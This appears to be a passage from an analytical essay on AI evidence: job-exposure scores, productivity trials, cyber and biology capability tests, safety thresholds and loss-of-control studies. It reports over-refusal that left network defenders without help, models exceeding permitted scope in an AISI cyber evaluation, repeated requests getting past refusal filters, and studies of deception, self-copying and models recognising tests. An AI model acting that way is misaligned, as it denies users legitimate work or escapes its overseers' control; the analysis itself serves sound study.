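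These striking examples are weak evidence about the scores as a whole. Across all occupations, ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and weaker growth, so the scores explain about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 2.4 per cent in Coelli and Borland's regression. The pandemic may partly explain the closer fit, since it hit restaurants and shops, where many jobs had high scores.

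### Evidence that could bear on the 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne can answer all such comparisons by saying that they made no forecast. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the jobs added since 2013. But if employment figures cannot count against their estimate, they cannot support it either, so its supporters need other evidence.

Even a regression that fitted job growth perfectly could not have tested the headline figure. Halving every Oxford score would leave the regression's fit and the AUC unchanged, but it would reduce the headline figure to zero. Job growth data can help test whether the scores rank occupations informatively, but not whether to accept 47 or 9 per cent.

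A direct test would look for any workplace where machines do all of an occupation's work, even if most firms still use people. One such workplace is enough to confirm technical potential for that occupation, which means that machines could do the work at some price. Suppose a researcher draws 50 occupations at random from the high-risk group, with an average score of 0.9. If the scores are right, machines could take over about 45 of them. Finding real examples for 40 would support the Oxford figure. Finding examples for only 10 would be weaker evidence against it, because firms may have found the other 40 too expensive to automate. The researcher could then pay engineers to try to automate a few of those.

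Finding a task that machines can't do is quicker. An Oxford label of 1 means that machines can do all of an occupation's tasks, so one essential task they can't do makes the label wrong. Coelli and Borland object in this way to the label for accountants, who have to interview a firm's staff.

The raters considered the equipment available in 2013, whereas the text gave a timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two". If an AI system can interview staff in 2026, that supports the claim about two decades, but it doesn't make the label correct for 2013.

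### Exposed jobs before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 seems to give researchers who work with the newer exposure scores a convenient date for comparison. If language models were putting people out of work, exposed occupations should have begun to do worse after that.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each of 22 broad occupation groups were to be claiming benefits in each state. It measures exposure as the share of tasks that language models could affect, which ranged from 7 per cent in construction to 74 per cent in computing and mathematics.

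In the most exposed groups, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and levelled off in the quarters after. Frank and colleagues found the same pattern with other exposure scores, including one based on records of what people do with Claude.

Frank and colleagues' main alternative explanation is interest rates, which the US central bank began to raise eight months before ChatGPT's launch. When they left interest rates out of their regression, exposure appeared to have a large effect after November 2022. When they allowed interest rates to affect exposed jobs differently from others, that effect was no longer significant and explained less than a thousandth of the variation. A researcher who only compared the years before and after the launch would have attributed to AI a change that higher interest rates explain about as well.

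This is good evidence against using the launch as a natural experiment, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. Benefit claims miss graduates who have never had a job. To cover them, Frank and colleagues analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that classes graduating from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs less often than earlier classes. That gap also opened before ChatGPT. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk for computer workers rose after the launch. The records also end in October 2025, before companies released the models that can finish several days' work.

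*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the research organisation Equitable Growth, describes a similar retreat by the researchers behind another study. They had linked exposure to weak employment among people early in their careers, but in February 2026 they acknowledged that the declines before 2024 probably had more to do with the wider economy. Equitable Growth concludes that nobody can yet compare exposure scores with evidence, which goes too far. Nobody can yet isolate AI's effect on employment, but the claim in the 2023 rubric is about working time, and anyone can test that by timing a clerk with and without AI.

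### Whether the scores measure AI or thinking

The effect of interest rates can look like an effect of AI because exposed jobs share other features, above all that they are desk jobs. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai tested how much the exposure scores measure beyond such shared features. Across 773 occupations, an index of how much thinking an occupation requires had a correlation of 0.85 with Felten's score and 0.70 with GPT-4's labels from 2023. Felten's score and the GPT-4 labels had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, but only about −0.3 with routine work. The older measure of routine work, which made the Oxford scores redundant, therefore overlaps little with the new scores.

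People in jobs with high exposure earn more. When Rai compared occupations that require equal amounts of thinking, the association reversed, and higher exposure went with lower pay. The formula for a partial correlation shows how this can happen:

remaining correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between exposure and pay, r₂ between exposure and thinking, and r₃ between thinking and pay. With Rai's 0.70 for r₂ and invented values of 0.3 for r₁ and 0.5 for r₃, the result is −0.08. The positive association between exposure and pay has become slightly negative because, in this example, exposure went with higher pay only because both went with thinking.

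A high correlation with thinking isn't a fault in itself, because desk jobs may well be more exposed than manual ones. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in GPT-4's labels unexplained, and that half may contain information about AI or only the rater's quirks. For pay, Rai's results favour the second possibility, because a much-cited pre-ChatGPT divergence in wages between more and less exposed jobs nearly vanished in the same comparison.

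Webb's patent-based score had a correlation of only 0.13 with thinking. This shows that the score is distinct from thinking, but not that it is correct, because random numbers would also have a low correlation. Rai notes that the patent score's validity is untested.

### Recorded use as a check

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, built a measure called "observed exposure" from records of what people do with Claude. A task counts as covered if it meets two conditions:

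- The 2023 labels of Eloundou and colleagues rate it as one that a language model could do in half the time, alone or with further software.
- Claude's records contain enough work-related use of that kind.

Tasks that people hand over completely to Claude get full weight, and tasks it only helps with get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by time. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 per cent, while cooks, lifeguards and others who make up 30 per cent of workers score zero. The 2023 labels mark potential in 94 per cent of computing and mathematics tasks, but Claude covers only 33 per cent.

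Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97 per cent of the recorded use was for tasks labelled as possible in 2023. Only about half of all tasks had that label, so this share is much higher than chance would produce. This supports the labels, though a large part of the use is programming, which few raters would have failed to label as possible.

The finished measure can't provide further support for the labels, because it counts a task only if the labels rate it as possible. Suppose the labels rate 50 of 100 tasks as possible, and people use AI for 20 of the 100, picked at random. About 10 of those 20 will be among the 50 rated as possible. The filter sets the other 10 to zero, and the resulting measure has a correlation of about 0.33 with the labels, even though the tasks were picked without regard to them.

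Anthropic also compared observed exposure with the US government's job projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 labels alone showed no such link, so the usage records must have contributed to it. But the projections are forecasts that could be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't show that observed exposure predicts actual job growth. Massenkoff and McCrory write that earlier projections had added little to a simple continuation of past trends.

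The results also depend on who uses Claude. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that people in computing and mathematics hold 3.4 per cent of American jobs but account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of its use by businesses. Workers who prepare food hold 8.8 per cent of jobs but account for 0.7 per cent of conversations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, the link between the conversations and the government's projections weakened by 45 per cent.

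They also estimated how exposure affected employment after 2022. Replacing consumer conversations with business use reversed the sign of the estimate, although the labels and the regression stayed the same. Usage records are therefore good evidence of what Claude's users do with it, but poor evidence about people who don't use it, including any who have already lost their jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers. This null result is somewhat informative because they estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. They would therefore have seen a doubling of unemployment in that group from 3 to 6 per cent. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

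### Programmers with and without AI

A field trial avoids most of these problems by randomly deciding when people may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one for METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

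The programmers described each task before the coin toss, so access to AI couldn't influence how they divided up their work. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or changes, and found increases of 14 to 51 per cent. Those counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code or people may split the same work into more pieces.

Becker and colleagues measured

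change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their task times by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20 per cent. It had actually increased them by 19 per cent. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes but needed 71. Specialists in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic, predicting savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. The programmers had logged the times themselves, so they could have noticed the slowdown from their records.

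The confidence interval runs from +2 to +39 per cent, so the size of the slowdown is much less certain than its direction. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warn against concluding that AI slows programmers in general. The programmers in this study knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had demanding standards. Experiments with invented tasks had found time savings of 21 and 56 per cent. In one of them, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in a model's training data.

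The trial is strong evidence against the common practice of inferring time saved from users' own impressions. It also shows why a good score on programming tests was not enough in 2025 to predict that experts would work faster.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The raw results from METR (2026) cover 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks:

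| Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new participants | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR believes AI probably did save time, and more than these figures suggest. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

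The bias from withheld tasks can be large. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI shortens seven of them to 57 minutes and three to 15 minutes, which reduces the total time by 26 per cent. If the programmer withholds those three from the trial, the measured reduction is 5 per cent.

Recording the time spent on each task also became harder, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

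METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both refusals and withheld tasks. Participants all used AI on the same task, making a program for training a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The result covers a single task with an easily measured outcome, and because it compares two models, it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI.

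Trials of this kind provide little evidence about a whole company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Because the assessment measures progress on benchmarks, it can't confirm that such progress carries over to other work. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

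### Real work at Epoch AI and in 718 firms

Epoch AI tests models on its own office work, and its staff judge the output by the standards they apply to each other, so the test needs no comparison group. In the October round, they gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). None of the output passed, and the newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

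Models can lead the benchmarks and still disappoint an employer partly because most benchmarks mainly test clearly defined work. Hong and colleagues found in October that AI did better on such work, including programming and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. They showed Fable 5.1 many graphics in Epoch's style and asked for a new one. It produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer, given the same task, drew a simple one.

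A result of 0 out of 11 is not decisive, because an AI that could do 20 per cent of such tasks acceptably would still fail all 11 about 9 per cent of the time (0.8¹¹ = 0.086). The tasks also come from one small research organisation, so they are poor evidence about work in a hospital or a warehouse.

Six models are also too few to show whether a higher benchmark score predicts better work. If the correlation across six models were 0.7, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.96. A useful estimate would require grading the work of dozens of models by hand.

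Faster work on single tasks may also not raise a firm's output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked 718 firms using 300 million recorded work events, such as code changes and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare firms already using it with those that had yet to adopt it. AI raised coding productivity, but output and employment changed less than that gain would suggest.

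When developers used AI agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, more of the changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. A trial that timed only how long the code took to write would have found a large gain, while employment records would have shown almost no effect, and both results would have been accurate.

### What each check can show, and for how long

| Kind of check | What it can show | Main weakness | How fast it dates |
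|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting employment | whether the order of occupations carries information about later job growth | demand, cost and law also affect jobs, and the level of the scores goes untested | slowly, but the answer takes years to arrive |
| Agreement with another measure | whether two methods pick out the same tasks | both may share a mistake, or one may contain the other | whenever either measure changes |
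| Distinctness from other explanations | whether a score adds anything to routine work, thinking or interest rates | what is left over may be noise | slowly, though each new explanation needs its own test |
| Field trial | how much AI changed time or output under known conditions | few people and tasks, and some people refuse to work without AI | within months |

Field trials are the best evidence for a claim about working time, but they go out of date fastest. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it grows about tenfold in a year. A trial that takes a year from first session to publication would therefore describe systems that could complete tasks only a tenth as long as current systems can. METR's figure of 19 per cent is now a historical result from early 2025. Its finding that experts misjudged their own speed should last longer, because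 it concerns people, although both results come from only 16 experts.

A firm that wants to know whether AI saves its clerk time on invoices can run its own trial. It should choose the invoices first, toss a coin for each one, and count the minutes spent on checking and corrections. Suppose an invoice takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a saving of 2 minutes would make the system worth buying. The number of invoices needed in each group is

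2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 2² = 98

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a saving of that size. The firm needs about 200 invoices, roughly a week of the clerk's time, and can repeat the trial whenever it changes the system.

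## From capability scores to statements about risk

A firm that times its clerk on 200 invoices wants to know the average, because it pays for every hour. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even a very low average can be dangerous. If an AI system succeeds at a harmful task in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

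Under this rule, small differences near zero matter more than large ones near the top. Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent would hardly show on a chart of benchmark scores, yet it raises the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 10 to 63 per cent. An attacker with time for many attempts would gain almost nothing from an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent, though the clerk's firm would value it highly.

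Short tests can't detect low success rates. Even 100 failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of nearly 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A system with that rate has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts.

Some testers report how many tasks a model solved at least once. This count suits questions about danger but means little without the number of attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short cybersecurity challenges at least once, and that its average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a different set of cybersecurity tasks, was 59 per cent. A model with a 2 per cent success rate on each of 22 challenges would solve about 4 at least once with ten attempts at each, and about 19 with a hundred.

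### When repetition doesn't help

The 87 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose that one target in ten has a weakness that the system exploits in 20 per cent of attempts, and that the rest are safe. The average success rate is still 2 per cent. An attacker who tries 100 different targets once each still has an 87 per cent chance of success, but one who tries a single target 100 times has only a 10 per cent chance, because that target is probably safe. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who will accept any target much more than one who has a particular target in mind.

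Attempts can also have a price. If each one has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of succeeding first is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.29

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Money limits attackers too. At 2 per cent, a success takes 50 attempts on average, which is cheap at $1 each and beyond most people's means at $10,000.

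The tested task may also be only one of several steps. If harm requires two further steps, each with a one in ten chance of success and no second try, the 87 per cent falls to 0.9 per cent (0.87 × 0.1 × 0.1). But AI may raise the chance of success at the untested steps too. If a new model doubled that chance for each of these two steps, the risk would quadruple while the score on the tested task stayed the same.

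### The chain from score to harm

A task score covers the first of the five links between an AI system and actual damage:

| Link | What an analyst has to find out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | whether the system can do the harmful task | task scores, with the test conditions |
| Access | who can use the system for it | release plans, tests of the safeguards, the strength of downloadable models |
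| Intent or malfunction | whether anyone would try, or the system might do it unasked | crime reports, records of how systems behave |
| Defences | what would stop the attempt or limit it | exercises against real organisations |
| Consequences | how much damage a success does, and whether anyone can repair it | past incidents |

Suppose that in a test, clerks accept 60 per cent of the fake invoices an AI system writes. To estimate the yearly losses, an analyst also needs to know that 1,000 fraudsters would like to use it, that 30 per cent of them can get access, that each sends ten invoices, that the firms' other checks miss 5 per cent of the fakes that clerks accept, and that a paid fake costs $5,000:

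1,000 × 0.3 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $450,000

Only the 0.6 comes from the test. If the number of fraudsters and the share that the checks miss could each be three times higher or lower than assumed, the total could be nine times higher or lower. Testing another thousand fake invoices wouldn't narrow that range much.

The $450,000 isn't all due to AI either. If the same fraudsters could fool clerks half the time with invoices they wrote themselves, AI would add only $75,000, assuming it doesn't attract new fraudsters or let existing ones send more invoices. A claim that AI increases a risk therefore needs a comparison with what people can do without it.

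Evidence about access changes quickly. Developers can refuse dangerous requests, but repeated attempts can get past their safeguards. A filter that stops 99 per cent of such requests has a 63 per cent chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent requests, unless the company closes the account first. People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. In internal tests in 2025, AISI found that the best downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models overall in cybersecurity, and it later measured a narrower gap. It cautioned that this didn't show whether downloadable models would match the most recent jumps in capability.

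A malfunction can cause harm without a criminal's involvement, so assessing that risk requires evidence of how a system behaves when nobody has asked it to do damage. OpenAI describes a routine cyber evaluation by AISI in July 2026 in which models went beyond the permitted scope in 19 events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another company's models. A success rate would not reveal such events, and might even include forbidden shortcuts as successes. Calculating how often the events occurred would require the total number of runs.

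Cyber defences are easy to overrate. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gained deep access to the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. This is a tiny sample, but it shows that an organisation with a security team can still miss an attack.

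### A hardened network in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in the spring was on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network has stronger security and that its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the most protected part of the network, and they had to work out how without human help.

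Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The five hours in the headline refer to a single run, which cost about $50. The median describes the model better.

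At these success rates, the cost of repeated attempts no longer matters much. At $168 an attempt, an attacker with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt would spend $8,400 on average for one success, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed only one attempt each time. Cost would deter few attackers under these conditions, so the other links in the chain, and the conditions, now matter more.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further conditions. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. An error in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. One of the usual security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was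 small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier. Others probably limited the models' performance. Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or an expert's guidance could have improved the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Twelve successes in 12 runs would normally imply, at 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent, but only on the one network tested. Every run had the same set-up error, and if the models relied on that error, all 12 might have failed without it. The runs are therefore closer to one observation than to 12 as evidence about hardened networks in general. The useful next tests are a repeat with the error corrected, another with defenders who respond, and several on different networks.

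The result supports a strong claim about capability. Without human help, two models can break into at least one carefully secured network that nobody deliberately made vulnerable, if no one is responding to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do this under the same conditions, so the set-up error alone doesn't explain the success. A company can't infer from the result how likely it is to suffer such an attack next year, because that depends on who has access to the models without safeguards and whether its staff would notice.

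### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do physical lab work. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

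Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and very few people completed all three:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the most successful core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, so a calculation that assumed 100 independent attempts would have predicted far more success. But each attempt in a laboratory takes time, and a novice who doesn't understand a mistake is likely to repeat it.

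The low completion rates also made the trial much less informative than planned. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. With a base rate of 6.6 per cent, they calculate that it had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds, or a rise to about 12 per cent. It would have missed such an effect nearly two times out of three. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

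There were signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, they added an analysis that combined all the tasks. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

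AI helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. The paper's headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much of the benefit disappears in a laboratory. It is still a good reason not to use a score on written questions to estimate practical help.

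The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the models it tested are all now more than a year old. Its results support the statement that the models of mid-2025 didn't transform what novices could do in eight weeks. They provide little evidence about the models of December 2026, or about trained biologists, who are better able to recognise a wrong answer. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the 5 per cent isn't an estimate of the share of novices who could carry out a whole project.

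### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Several AI developers have written safety frameworks in which they describe a dangerous capability in advance, choose tests for it, and commit to certain safeguards if a model has it. This capability threshold is a cut-off, like the 0.7 in the Oxford study, but crossing it is supposed to change what the company does.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level, and delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described the model as having "reached critical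 hacking abilities", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's.

Failing to rule out a capability is a reasonable basis for precautions, but it doesn't demonstrate that a model has the capability. By late November, OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, and according to Constantin, AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. AISI's results fit the second definition quite well, because the models attacked a hardened target and received only a goal. The results can't show that the models meet the first definition, which concerns many real systems.

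Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up in AI development. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast, not evidence that a current model passed a particular test. Outsiders could check it more easily if it came with a date and a measurable result.

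Acting on a forecast still makes sense when precautions take time. If a company needs six months to secure its systems and expects a model to become dangerous in four, waiting for proof would leave it unprotected for at least six months after the danger begins. Some forecasts will be wrong, though, and the company will then have taken precautions too early.

A model can also cross a threshold without posing a high risk, since some thresholds are meant to give warning while the risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

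Risk can also be low without good evidence that it is low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict for METR on the August report's treatment of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

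This affects how long the conclusion will last. If the risk is low because models aren't capable enough, each more capable model requires a new assessment. Good defences might have kept the risk low for longer. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review, though it made no redactions.

Misalignment is hard to rule out because separate lines of evidence may depend on the same assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", using four lines of evidence that individually make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each line of evidence is four times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. Four independent lines would then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 256 (4⁴). If all four depended on the model not realising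 when it was being tested, the combined factor could be little more than 4. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What the evidence on loss of control covers

Loss of control means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and would generalise to real use.

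They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence on strategic deception was the broadest. The two studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would generalise to real use.

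The scoring rule used by Uuk and colleagues helps explain their cautious verdict. They count a study as speculative if it is rated insufficient on any one of the three questions, however well it does on the others. That rule works well for deciding whether a study proves something but would work badly for deciding whether to take precautions, because even weak evidence of a serious danger can justify them. Uuk and colleagues make this point too, and add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible. They also warn of a bias in the other direction, since striking positive results attract more attention and were more likely to get into their sample. The systems in the studies date from mid-2025 at the latest.

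Popular benchmarks help even less. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025; cited in Caban's *Measurement Without Validity*, 2026) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. It found no questions that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Of the questions relevant to the rules, 61.6 per cent concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent concerned reliable performance.

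Caban describes this as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", which is too broad because Prandi and colleagues looked only at a selection of widely used benchmarks. Specialised tests do exist, including the two studies of self-copying that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. The finding does mean that a model's average score on the usual benchmarks contains almost no direct information about these dangers.

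### False alarms and false reassurance

Anyone who sets a threshold has to accept some false alarms and some missed dangers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models, miss the other two, and flag 98 harmless ones. About 84 per cent of the alarms will be false, even though the test is fairly accurate.

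Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. Suppose each alarm delays a release at a cost of $50 million, and the delay gives the developer time to prevent half of the harm from a dangerous model. The 116 delays cost $5.8 billion. If each dangerous model would otherwise do $20 billion of damage, the delays prevent $180 billion of harm, far more than they cost. If each would do $500 million of damage, the delays prevent only $4.5 billion, and the developer should use a stricter test before delaying a release.

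The harm from false alarms is harder to measure in dollars. Axios reported that many people who defend computer networks had trouble getting help from leading models because the models refused so many of their requests. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, which reduces the harm from false alarms without giving everybody the same access. Repeated false warnings can also lead people to ignore the next one.

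False reassurance is easier to overlook because it often comes from a result that isn't statistically significant. The biology trial had about a 64 per cent chance of missing a doubling of the odds, while the usual limit on the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. That balance suits a journal that wants to avoid publishing false discoveries. A regulator who treated the same result as an all-clear would accept a far greater chance of missing a danger than of raising a false alarm. The regulator should therefore decide before the trial how large an effect would matter and make the trial large enough to detect it.
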